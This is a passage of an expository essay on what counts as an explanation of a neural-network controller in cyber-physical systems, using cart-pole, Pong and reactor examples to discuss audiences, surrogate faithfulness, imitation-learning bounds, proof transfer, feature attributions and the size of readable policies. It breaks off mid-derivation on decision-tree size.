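# What counts as an explanation of a learned controller in cyber-physical systems, and for whom

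## What is a learned controller, and what about it can be explained?

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on something physical, such as an aircraft, a chemical plant, a car or a building's cooling system. The controller is the part of the software that sets the next command. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, as an equation with a few adjustable constants or as a list of rules, so anyone who wanted to know why a valve had opened could check the equation or the rules. A learned controller instead uses a trained function, usually a neural network, to map the measured state of the system to a command. Its behaviour depends on numbers set during training, and a person can learn very little by reading them.

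People who build, certify, operate or investigate such systems therefore ask for explanations, but they mean different things by the word. A seminar held in January 2019 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, was an early attempt to sort this out. Its report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), lists four questions that become harder to answer as systems grow more complex: why the system responded as it did, how it will react to given inputs, how it can reach a given goal, and what caused a failure and how to reproduce it. The participants noticed that they used "explainability" in different senses, and one of the four working groups tried to define it. The group's main result was that a system is explainable only in some respect and to some group of people.

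### The closed loop

Let x(t) stand for the state of the physical system at step t and u(t) for the command that the controller issues at that step. Two equations then describe the whole arrangement:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

u(t) = π(x(t))

The function f describes the physics, giving the next state from the current state and the command. The function π is the policy, which the controller uses to map the state to a command. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the closed loop, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), in which each command affects the state the controller receives next.

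The standard small example is a cart that balances a pole. The cart runs on a straight track with the pole hinged on top, and the controller can only push the cart left or right. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the controller applies a force between −10 and +10 newtons every 0.025 seconds. An attempt fails when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole tilts more than 0.7 radians, about 40 degrees. *Evolving Spiking Neural Networks for Nonlinear Control Problems* (2019) sets the tilt limit at 12 degrees instead, so even the statement that a controller "keeps the pole up" is incomplete without the limits.

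For the cart, f comes from mechanics. Two differential equations give the accelerations, and a simulator uses them to update the state in small time steps. *Training Reinforcement Neurocontrollers Using the Polytope Algorithm* uses Euler's method with steps of 0.02 seconds. At each step, the method multiplies each quantity's current rate of change by the step length and adds the result to that quantity. A pole that leans by 0.05 radians and turns at 0.5 radians per second will therefore lean by 0.06 radians one step later, whatever the controller does. The force at step t changes the velocities at t+1 but the angle only at t+2, so nobody can judge a command by the next angle.

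The same work also describes a policy that uses a small neural network. The network has four inputs, one for each state variable, five hidden units that each pass a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, and one output between 0 and 1, from which a fixed rule derives the force. It has 25 connection weights, not counting any constant offsets, so a patient reader could calculate the force for any state by hand. The reader would still not know, for example, why the cart tends to drift to the right before it settles, or whether there is any state from which it will drop the pole.

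Real systems are more complicated than the two equations. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that part of the state is unobserved in almost all of them. For example, no sensor measures the wear on a motor or the buildup in a pipe. Sensors and actuators also lag. An odd movement may therefore be caused by something that was never an input to π.

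### How a policy comes about

Engineers obtain neural policies in two main ways, reinforcement learning and imitation. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward, a number that scores each step, and training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over many attempts. *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026) gives a typical reward for the cart. The controller earns +1 for each step with the pole upright, minus |x| + 0.1|ẋ| + |θ| + 0.5|θ̇|, where x is the position of the cart, θ is the angle of the pole, and a dot marks a velocity. The designers chose these coefficients. Under them, if the cart is at rest one unit off centre and the pole is perfectly upright and still, the step earns zero because the position penalty cancels the +1.

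In imitation, someone or something already does the task, and training makes the new policy's commands as close as possible to the recorded ones. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) includes an example on the cart, in which an equation is fitted to the actions of an existing policy. The teacher may also be an optimising controller, which uses a model of f at every step to search possible sequences of future commands for the one with the lowest cost. This search can take too long, because a controller has to keep pace with its system. As Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note, that may mean answering within milliseconds for a robot, though a building can wait minutes. Engineers can instead run the search in advance on many states and train a network to reproduce its answers.

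How a controller was trained affects how it can be explained. If a network was trained to copy an optimiser, one can inspect the optimiser's explicit cost function to see what it was trading off in a given state. This explains the optimiser's choice, and it applies to the network only where the two agree. A network trained by reinforcement learning has no optimiser to inspect, and the reward function is the only written record of the intended behaviour.

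### What one may ask about

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain: a single action, a sequence of interactions between controller and environment, or the policy as a whole. For physical systems, two more targets are worth adding, the failure and the training objective, because people ask about both and the answers are not found in the first three.

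In the cart example, "Why did it push left with 6 newtons just then?" is a question about one command, and the answer lies in π at a single state. "Why did it swing out to the right before it came to rest?" is about a stretch of behaviour, and π alone cannot answer it because the commands and the physics together produce the swing. "Does the controller ever push away from the side to which the pole leans?" is about the whole policy, meaning π over all states, including those that no test run has visited.

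An inquiry into a failure has to leave open where the fault was. The policy may have chosen badly. A bearing may have worn, so that f was no longer the f of the training simulator. A sensor may have reported the wrong angle, so that the policy responded properly to a state that did not exist. The fault may also lie in the training objective. If the cart keeps returning quickly to the centre while the pole is in no danger, the |x| term in the reward accounts for it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that system owners often have no clear picture of what they want to optimise, and that people discover neglected goals only after training on the stated one. They recommend reporting each component of the reward separately so that stakeholders can see the trade-offs.

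### Explanation for whom

The Dagstuhl working group tested its ideas on a car navigation system that must find the quickest way home. The driver wonders why the route leaves the freeway only to rejoin it at the next opportunity. The system chose this route because a radio message reported an accident on the stretch in between. The message log explains this perfectly to an engineer, but it is far too long and technical for the average driver. A symbol on the map works better for the driver, though it contains the same information. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) sets out the group's definition at length. It concludes that a representation counts as an explanation only relative to a target group, and only if working through it makes a representative member of that group understand the thing in question. A representative member has the background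 typical of the group, so one driver who cannot read maps does not disqualify the symbol.

Later that year, *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) brought the idea into requirements engineering, the discipline of stating what a system must do and how well. Its distant aim was a certification process for explainability. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) restates its definition as follows: E explains aspect Y of X to target group G in context C when anyone representative of G who processes E in that context comes to understand that aspect of X. For the cart, X is the controller, Y might be its choice of a leftward push at a certain moment, G the control engineers, and C an afternoon with the recorded data. If C is instead half a second before the pole falls, the same E may no longer explain anything to the same engineers.

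Bohlender and Köhl admit that the definition moves the difficulty from "explanation" to "understanding", but reply that understanding is more tangible because psychologists study it and engineers have a fair sense of when they understand a system. They also insist that the feeling of having understood is not enough. One test they suggest is whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after reading the explanation. The test has a serious flaw, which they acknowledge: an engineer who is simply given the corrected code can fix the bug without understanding anything.

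 Without an agreed test of understanding, nobody can use the definition to separate an explanation from a persuasive picture.

Leue and colleagues want to tighten the definition by adding a goal that the explanation serves and requiring that the information be provably correct and contribute measurably to understanding. For learned controllers, requiring proof seems too strict as part of a definition. It would exclude a simplified model that matches a network in nearly every state, but not all, instead of counting it as an imperfect explanation. It seems better to treat correctness as a standard that explanations can meet to varying degrees.

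### Why this and not that

The aspect Y usually has more structure than the question states. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and his first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what they had expected. They often leave the foil unstated.

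Suppose the controller pushes the cart left with 6 newtons. If the foil is a push to the right, a good answer is that the pole leans left and the cart has to get back under it. That answer doesn't help if the foil is a push left of 2 newtons, because the lean would also explain a gentle push. A better answer is that the pole was already falling fast. Someone else may ask why the push is so much stronger than it was a moment ago, and the answer is whatever changed in the state between the two moments.

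Contrast makes explaining easier because the answer need only cite what separates the fact from the foil and can leave out every other cause. It also ties the answer to what the questioner already knows, which is central to the analysis in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025). One of the Dagstuhl groups used the example "Why is the car braking?", to which one possible answer is that the road surface is poor. That answer tells a passenger who has been watching the potholes nothing new.

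According to Miller, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions have no foil. In their view, people typically ask these questions out of curiosity about a plain fact, and the answer must give an unbroken chain of causes. The contrastive account seems to fit questions about single commands and failures best. Someone who must approve a controller for every state it may meet has no particular surprise in mind, and so no obvious foil.

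### The main forms of explanation

An explanation of a learned controller can be local, accounting for one command in one state, or global, describing the whole policy. *An Overview on the Explainability of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jha, 2021) states that local explanations typically give a better understanding of what each input contributed, but the work it cites for this is on diabetes screening, which is weak evidence about controllers.

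Explanations also differ in whether the controller itself is readable. An explanation is post hoc when it is produced afterwards, for a controller that engineers trained without regard to whether anyone could read it. A controller is interpretable by construction when a readable object, such as a short equation or a decision tree, computes the commands in service. (Some authors, including Leue and colleagues, use "post hoc" for any explanation that follows the event.) The same decision tree could be the controller running on the cart or only a description, possibly wrong, of a network running there. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable imitation to an opaque one. The first number somewhat overstates how much work aims at interpretability, because 20 of the 54 concern policies that split a task into subtasks, and only 12 of those 20 set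 out to make the policy interpretable.

Four forms recur in the literature:

- A feature attribution assigns each input a share in the command, for example most of the push to the pole's angular velocity and little to the cart's position.
- A counterfactual names a change in the state that would have changed the command: had the pole leaned 0.02 radians less, the controller would have pushed right.
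- A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that someone fits to imitate the controller so that people can read it.
- A specification states what the closed loop must do over time, for example that the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical throughout a run.

A specification differs from the other three because it concerns the whole closed loop, not only π. A proof that the cart meets the specification gives no reason for any particular push. In Miller's terms, such a proof is closer to a justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it came about.

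Jha reviewed 120 articles and found the existing methods poorly suited to physical systems. The methods mostly leave out the surroundings, such as weather, vibration or network delay. They also present their results in low-level displays, such as heat maps laid over a time series, that users cannot easily interpret or act on.

### Four audiences and three standards

Papers list different groups of people who need explanations. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021) names users, developers and regulators as examples. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) distinguishes legal experts, researchers and regular users, and adds that the right level of detail depends on how long the reader will study the explanation. For controllers of physical systems, it helps to group people by the decision they have to make.

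Engineers must decide whether to change the controller, and whether to make the change in the network, the training data, the reward or the sensors. Certifiers, the authorities or independent assessors who judge a system before it enters service, must decide whether to allow it and under what conditions. Regulators use finer categories. Operators, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, supervise or work with the controller in service and must decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to step in. After an accident, investigators must establish what caused it and recommend changes, often with months to do so but only the recorded data to go on.

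An explanation given to any of these people can be judged by its faithfulness, compactness and actionability. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes the controller. Researchers measure it in several ways, such as by how often a surrogate and the network choose the same command. Compactness is how little a person must read to follow the explanation, which could be measured by the number of leaves in a tree or symbols in a formula. Actionability is how well the explanation enables its reader to choose and carry out the right next step. The Dagstuhl group on testing proposed a similar standard, which judges an explanation by the improvements a developer makes with its help.

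## When is an explanation faithful to the controller?

Suppose an engineer fits a decision tree to the network that balances the pole, so that colleagues can read the policy, and reports that the tree is 99% faithful. This usually means that the tree and the network gave the same command in 99% of a set of recorded states. It doesn't show that the tree would keep the pole up as the network does, that whatever is proved about the tree also holds for the network, or that the network computes its commands using the tree's tests of angle and speed, though colleagues may assume all three. Trees make up half of the surrogates that Saulières lists (17 of 34), but equations, rules and programs raise the same problem.

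### Four readings of "faithful"

Let π be the network's policy and π̂ the surrogate's. The least demanding reading is command agreement, the share of states in which both choose the same command:

F = Pr[π̂(x) = π(x)], with x drawn from some distribution d of states.

The engineer estimates F by counting agreements over a sample of states. If the command is a number, such as a force, exact equality is too strict, so the engineer measures the average or largest gap |π(x) − π̂(x)| instead. Either way, the result depends on d. A tree could agree with the network in 99% of the states from ordinary runs, where the pole is nearly upright, but agree much less often in the rare states where the pole is falling.

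A closed-loop match compares whole runs. Both controllers start from the same state, each drives its own copy of the system, and the engineer measures how far apart the two copies drift:

max over t ≤ T of ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖ ≤ β.

A looser version compares only the total costs J(π̂) and J(π), where J adds up a cost for every step.

Property preservation means that if the loop with the surrogate π̂ satisfies a stated requirement φ from every permitted start, the loop with the controller π does too. For example, φ might require the pole to stay within 12 degrees of vertical. Someone who uses the surrogate to look for faults needs the converse, that a violation by π̂ is also a violation by π.

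An explanation is causally accurate if the reasons it gives for an action are what caused the action. If it attributes a hard push to the pole's angular velocity, then changing the angular velocity while holding the other inputs fixed should change the push, and changing the inputs it leaves out should not. Testing this requires intervening on the network's inputs and observing the output.

The demands become stricter roughly in this order. A surrogate can preserve the 12-degree property while moving the cart along quite a different path. It can also match every run exactly while reading a different sensor than the network does, as long as the two sensors always show the same value.

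### Why agreement on commands does not guarantee the same behaviour

A run contains many commands. If the tree and the network agree with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps, a run of 200 steps (four seconds for a cart with a step of 0.02 seconds) contains at least one disagreement with probability

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

Real disagreements are not independent, because they cluster where the network switches from one command to another. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of disagreements, which is two per run, but it can change the 87% a great deal. The average agreement would be 99% if the tree were wrong throughout 1% of the runs and right in all the others, or if every run contained two disagreements at its most critical moment.

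What happens after a disagreement matters more than how often one occurs. A different command leads to a different next state, and the surrogate may then reach states that the network never visits, where nobody has compared the two. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound on the damage. Their subject is a learner that imitates an expert. Here the network is the expert and the surrogate the learner. Let ε be the probability of a disagreement in the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

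J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + T²ε.

One factor of T counts the steps at which the surrogate can make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. The other counts the steps that remain after the mistake, each of which may add as much as 1 to the cost. For T = 200 and ε = 0.01, the extra term is 400. The total cost of a 200-step run is at most 200, so the bound is uninformative for a tree with 99% agreement. Limiting the extra term to 2 would require ε = 0.00005, or agreement in 99.995% of states.

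This is a worst case, but not an idle one. Ross and colleagues recall an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. Given the correct previous item, it errs with probability ε. When it has to use its own previous prediction instead, the expected number of errors over T items can reach

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

For ε = 0.01 and T = 200, this comes to about 76 errors, whereas simply multiplying the 1% error rate by T gives two. The result may be better in a physical loop, because a reasonable controller corrects small deviations, or worse, because a pole stays down once it has fallen.

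Sampling alone can rarely establish the agreement that the bound requires. Suppose the engineer checks N independent states and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate were ε, the chance of finding none would be (1 − ε)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives ε ≈ 3/N, the 95% upper bound on the rate. Showing that ε is below 0.00005 therefore takes about 60,000 independent states with no disagreement. Successive states of a single run are not independent, so the 60,000 states from 300 runs of 200 steps do not suffice.

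Counting runs is often better than counting states because it measures behaviour, though it gives less information about single commands than the 60,000 states do. The engineer lets the network drive from a randomly chosen start and checks at every step what the tree would have done. If commands are discrete and the system is deterministic, the tree would have exactly reproduced any run without a disagreement. After 300 such runs with no disagreement, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the tree would depart from the network in at most 1% of runs from that distribution of starts.

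### Fitting the surrogate to the states it will meet

The quadratic bound comes from comparing the two policies only where the network goes. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose. It works in rounds:

1. Run the expert, record the states it visits and its commands there, and fit a first learner to them.
2. Run the learner, and record the states that it visits.
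3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, fit a new learner to the whole set, and return to step 2.

The procedure ends by keeping the learner that did best in validation. The data now include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead it into. If ε is the rate of disagreement with the expert in the states the learner visits, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong command can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant. With u = 5, T = 200 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 10, instead of the useless 400. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the bound is no better than before.

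DAgger is well suited to surrogates because the expert is a network, which can easily answer thousands of queries that would seriously burden a human driver. Its guarantee is still relative to the best policy that the surrogate's form allows. If no tree of the permitted size can imitate the network, more rounds will not help.

Later work has qualified the quadratic bound in both directions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a learner trained only on the expert's recorded runs can reach a cost that grows linearly with T, if the expert is deterministic, the learner uses the same rule at every step, and training minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving the expert's choice a low probability. The paper's main analysis assumes that the family of candidate policies contains the expert. A family of readable surrogates, such as ten-leaf trees,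 almost never contains the network's policy, which is why a surrogate's faithfulness is in question.

Imitation can fail more badly when commands vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which disturbances die out quickly by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. On these systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on the expert's runs must still have an error exponentially larger in T than its error on the training data. In the paper's simulation, sending no command eventually did better than every learned imitator. The proof assumes that the learner knows neither the physics nor what the expert would do outside the recorded runs. An engineer with a simulator and the network is in a much better position, but an accident investigator who fits an equation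 to flight data may not be. The result does not cover decision trees, because their output jumps from leaf to leaf and is therefore not smooth.

DAgger, when it counts disagreements, treats them all alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, point out that in most states a wrong command hardly matters, while in a few it loses everything. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state the weight

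w(x) = V(x) − min over u of Q(x, u).

V(x) is the total future reward if the network stays in control from state x, and Q(x, u) is the total if the controller first issues command u and the network then takes over. The weight is therefore the reward lost by issuing the worst possible command in that state. VIPER collects states as DAgger does, draws a new training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fits a tree to it. On the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, both methods produced trees with a perfect score, but VIPER's had 769 nodes and DAgger's had 7,967.

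An artificial example in the same work shows both the benefit and a drawback of weighting. In a row of states, the best policy walks left and, at one state, steps down to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy in all but 1/T of its steps, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but it earns T − α, where α is less than 1, from a second exit at the other end. With T = 300, a score for command agreement would be 99.7% for the policy that earns nothing and 0.3% for the one that earns almost the full reward.

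Bastani and colleagues conclude that agreement is the wrong thing to optimise, which is right if the goal is to build a good controller. But "always go right" misdescribes the network at nearly every step. Equal reward shows only that the surrogate performs the task as well as the network. On a version of the cart and pole in which the cart moves right, a tree with a single test and two leaves earned the full reward of 200, as the network did, but that does not establish that the network's actions depend on that test alone.

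### When a proof about the surrogate covers the network

People often build surrogates because a computer can check a tree exhaustively when the network is too complicated to check that way. Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong with one paddle and a wall. The network and a 31-node tree both averaged the maximum score over 50 runs. A solver then searched all permitted starts and found one from which the tree would lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings to and fro and may miss it. This doesn't contradict the perfect scores, because by the 3/N rule, 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

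The network did not have this fault, but the researchers say in a footnote that they cannot tell whether it has others. They repaired the tree by adding a question at the top that leads to a safer command (making the paddle one unit longer also fixed the problem). The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses, though the proof does not apply to the network.

For a proof to carry over, two conditions together are enough. The gap between the commands must be bounded in every state that the loop can reach,

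|π(x) − π̂(x)| ≤ ε for all x in R,

and the proof about the surrogate must show that its loop stays in R, and remains safe, even if something adds an arbitrary error of up to ε to each command. The argument then runs step by step. In any state in R, the network's command equals the surrogate's command plus a permitted error. The proof covers that error, so the next state is also in R, the gap is again at most ε, and so on for as long as the system runs.

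Control engineers developed this argument for the opposite purpose. They start with a predictive controller, an optimising controller that comes with proofs, and want to replace it with a fast network. A corollary in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) guarantees safety if the network's error stays within the command error that the predictive controller tolerates. The same logic applies when the copy is the readable object.

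Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, used a network to approximate a predictive controller that sets the coolant flow in a stirred chemical reactor between 0 and 2. They designed the predictive controller to plan with limits slightly tighter than the real ones, so that it could tolerate command errors of up to 0.0051, about a quarter of one percent of the range. They trained the network on 1.6 million examples, then ran it from 34,980 random starts and compared its commands with the predictive controller's at every step. The difference stayed within the tolerance throughout 99.87% of the runs. After allowing for a sampling error of about 0.87 percentage points, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, they could claim with 99% confidence that the network is safe and stable from at least 99% of starts. The procedure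 took roughly 500 hours on a desktop computer.

Such transfers can be fragile. An older method for making the predictive controller tolerant of errors would have allowed an error of at most 10^−41 on the same reactor, which no training could achieve. The result also applies to random starts and may not hold for up to 1% of them, so it is not enough for a certifier who asks about every permitted state.

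Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the statistics with geometry. Suppose the two controllers differ by at most ε₀ at the sampled states, and that neither changes its command faster than a known rate, L₁ for one and L₂ for the other. At any other state, the gap is at most

ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂) × (distance to the nearest sample).

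A dense enough set of samples therefore bounds the gap everywhere between them. For example, a cart might have four inputs, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, with ε₀ = 0.1 newtons, a tolerance of 0.6 newtons and rates that add up to 50 newtons per unit. Every state then needs a sample within 0.01 of it in each input, which requires 100 values per input, or 100 million samples in all. Ten inputs would require 10^20 samples.

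The certificate also depends on the rates being true upper bounds. Alsmeier and colleagues suggest estimating the predictive controller's rates by methods such as finite differences, which can miss the point where the controller's output changes fastest. The nearest sample must also lie in the same smooth region of that controller, and they concede that dense sampling alone does not ensure this.

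Trees fit badly into this scheme because a tree's command jumps at every threshold, and no finite rate bounds a jump. If the only commands are pushes of 10 newtons to the left or right, any disagreement is a difference of 20 newtons, which hardly any control loop will tolerate at an arbitrary moment. Transferring a proof this way therefore requires practically perfect agreement on R when commands are discrete.

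Controllers that read camera images raise a different problem, because a verification tool has to describe how each input evolves and nobody can write down the dynamics of thousands of pixels. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) avoid this by training small networks, which read the physical state (position, speed and so on), to imitate a large network that reads images. They compute the sets of states that the system could reach under the small networks, and widen these sets by a margin to allow for the difference between the small networks and the large one. To find the margin, they run both kinds of controller from k random starts and record the largest distance between the two paths from each start. For k = 99 and a confidence of 95%, the margin is the 95th smallest of these distances. If the widened sets still lie inside the goal region, the image-based controller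 reaches its goal with that confidence.

They tested this on a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a car that has to climb out of a valley. The method needs a laboratory where every image is paired with the system's true state. Its guarantee again applies to random starting states, and it does not cover lighting or weather that the laboratory did not reproduce.

### Deploying the readable controller

If nobody can bound the gap between the network and the surrogate, a simple way to make the proof apply is to remove the network and let the surrogate control the system. The proof then covers the controller in use, because the surrogate itself computes the commands. The repaired Pong tree is safe in this sense.

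In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the model it explains must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be the model itself. Readers generally cannot tell where the explanation is wrong, and they have to trust two models instead of one. Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate. She argues that a readable model can often do as well where the inputs are few and meaningful, and that people who prefer a black box should have to show that they need it.

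For a controller with a few physical inputs, I find the argument hard to resist, and the trees for the cart and for Pong support it. One objection is that the tree may perform worse than the network or have to grow too large to read. On a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree earned 4,014 points against the network's 4,189, a loss of 4%, but it had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a computer can always trace the rules behind a deep VIPER tree's command, but a person cannot do the computation. Such a tree is a faithful explanation of itself and is easier to verify than a network, but it is too large for a person to read.

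The more transparent controller can also be too slow to use. In the reactor experiment, the system needed a new command every 0.1 seconds. The predictive controller took 0.71 seconds on average to solve its optimisation, while the network took 3 milliseconds.

Input dimension is the harder obstacle. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), a thesis that cites Rudin in favour of trees, acknowledges that trees struggle with images. A test on the brightness of one pixel has no physical meaning, and a tree of such tests would be no more readable than a network. A network can first convert the image into positions and speeds for a tree to use, but the tree then explains only what happens after the network has estimated where the runway is.

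Marton addresses a loss that occurs earlier, during conversion. Most tree controllers start as a network or a tree with gradual splits, and they lose performance when converted into a tree with sharp splits. He avoids the conversion by training trees with sharp splits directly by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. When this works, there is no original network that the tree has to match.

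### Do feature attributions name the real causes?

A feature attribution makes a claim about causes, and so causal accuracy is the right test for it. The most popular kind borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, give the version for policies. The players are the n inputs, and the share of input i is

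φᵢ = Σ over C of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where C runs over all sets of inputs that do not contain i. The value v(C) is the average command one would expect if one knew only the inputs in C. The formula adds the inputs one by one in every possible order and averages how much input i changes the expectation when it joins.

Each input's share depends on how one fills in the unknown inputs. Qian and Zhao draw them from the states that actually occur together with the known ones, to respect correlations. Suppose the cart has two sensors for the pole's angular velocity, which always agree, and the network reads only sensor A. The command is 6 newtons and the average command over all states is zero. Knowing either sensor's reading alone leads one to expect 6 newtons, so each sensor contributes 6 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, and each receives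 a share of 3 newtons. Sensor B receives this share even though cutting its wire would not change the network's command.

Filling in each input independently of the others correctly gives B a share of zero. However, the calculation then feeds the network impossible states in which A shows a spinning pole and B a motionless one. This does no harm here because the network ignores B, but a network that uses both inputs may respond to such states in ways unrelated to its behaviour in service. I know of no choice that is right for every question. An engineer who wants to know what the network computes should prefer the independent version, and someone who wants to know what can be inferred about the situation from its commands may prefer the other.

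Qian and Zhao then build surrogates from the attributions. They group the attribution vectors by command, find points on the boundary between each pair of groups, translate these points back into states, and fit trees and regressions to them. An earlier method inferred the command at each boundary point from its distance to the groups, which is ambiguous when there are more than two commands. Qian and Zhao instead use the network's own output as the label. This guarantees correct labels at the chosen points, but there are only 36 of them for a game with nine commands. Because these points are not a random sample of states, a tree that matched all 36 labels would still have no guaranteed bound on how often it disagrees with the network over all states. Even if the sample were random, the 95% upper bound on that disagreement rate would be about 8%.

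For controllers that read images, attributions take the form of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that supposedly matter. Researchers had used these maps to conclude, for example, that an agent playing an Atari game was attending to a certain object. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested such conclusions by changing elements of the game, and found that the agent's behaviour often did not change as the maps suggested. They recommended using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by intervention. The agents and methods are now old, but the recommendation applies to any attribution that has not been tested by intervention.

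Another line of research replaces the shares with a guarantee. A set S of inputs is sufficient for the network's command at state x if

π(x′) = π(x) for every x′ in the domain D that has the same values as x on S.

Suppose the pole leans left at 3 degrees and is falling at a certain speed, and the network pushes left whatever the cart's position and velocity. Angle and angular velocity are then sufficient to determine the command. A verification program proves this if it searches exhaustively for a state with the same angle and angular velocity but a different command, and finds no such counterexample. To shrink the set, one starts with all the inputs and tries dropping them one at a time, keeping only those whose removal produces a counterexample. If the domain lets the two sensors vary separately, this procedure drops B and keeps A.

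The guarantee covers only D. If D includes combinations that cannot occur, the set may contain inputs that never matter in practice, and if D is too narrow, the set may not be sufficient in operation. Dropping the inputs in a different order can also yield a different, equally valid set. A sufficient set also does not establish which input was the actual cause of an event, which has a stricter definition. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Katz and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from single decisions to controllers. Its method explains several steps of a run together and uses the system's transitions to exclude states that could not follow one another, which makes the search smaller.

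The main practical limit is how long the search takes. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues studied a related question, how far one can move a Pong state before the command changes. For a small network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on each of four states and timed out on a fifth state after an hour. For their tree, the same analysis took under three seconds per state. Tools have improved since, but finding a sufficient set requires one such search for every input that one tries to drop, and the result explains only one command in one state.

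## How small must an explanation be before a person can follow it?

VIPER's tree for the running robot has 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read. Researchers who want readable controllers therefore try to make them small, and usually report some count as evidence of success. What they count depends on the kind of model, and a low count does not guarantee that people will understand the controller.

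### Measures of size

A small decision tree shows what the usual measures of size mean. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller for a building with ten rooms and two heaters. Its tree tests whether room 2 is at or below 20.625 degrees and then, whatever the result, tests the same for room 5. The tree has four leaves, each with a setting for both heaters, and three decision nodes, because the test on room 5 appears in both branches. Its depth, the largest number of tests on the way to a leaf, is two. A binary tree with L leaves has L − 1 decision nodes and 2L − 1 nodes in total, so the same tree looks almost twice as large in a paper that counts all nodes as in one that counts only leaves.

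Researchers measure the size of a list of if-then rules by counting the rules or the predicates, which are single comparisons such as "angle > 0.02". They can measure a formula by counting its symbols, so x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has a size of five. For either one, they can also measure the time someone needs to work out a command by hand.

That last measure comes closest to simulatability, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's term for how well a person can work through a model in their head. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) separates two senses of the term, how hard it is to compute one command from one state and how hard it is to read through the whole policy. The two are nearly the same for a linear formula or a small network, because every command uses every weight. They can differ greatly for a tree.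 In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, computing one command takes only ten tests, but reading the whole policy means reading all 1,023. Kohler and colleagues report Lipton's conclusion that a compact network can be easier to take in as a whole than a very deep tree.

Which measure of size matters depends on the question. A person can learn why the cart just moved left by following one path through the decision tree, but to learn whether the controller ever pushes the wrong way, they must check every path or have a computer search them.

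### The same controller in different languages

Suppose a controller's command is the sum of its inputs, u = x₁ + … + xₙ, where each input lies between −1 and 1. An engineer wants a decision tree that tests one variable at a time, issues a constant command at each leaf, and never differs from the controller's command by more than ε.

The states that reach a given leaf then form a box with sides s₁, …, sₙ. Between the lowest and the highest corner of this box, the sum changes by s₁ + … + sₙ. A constant can be within ε of all these values only if

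s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ 2ε.

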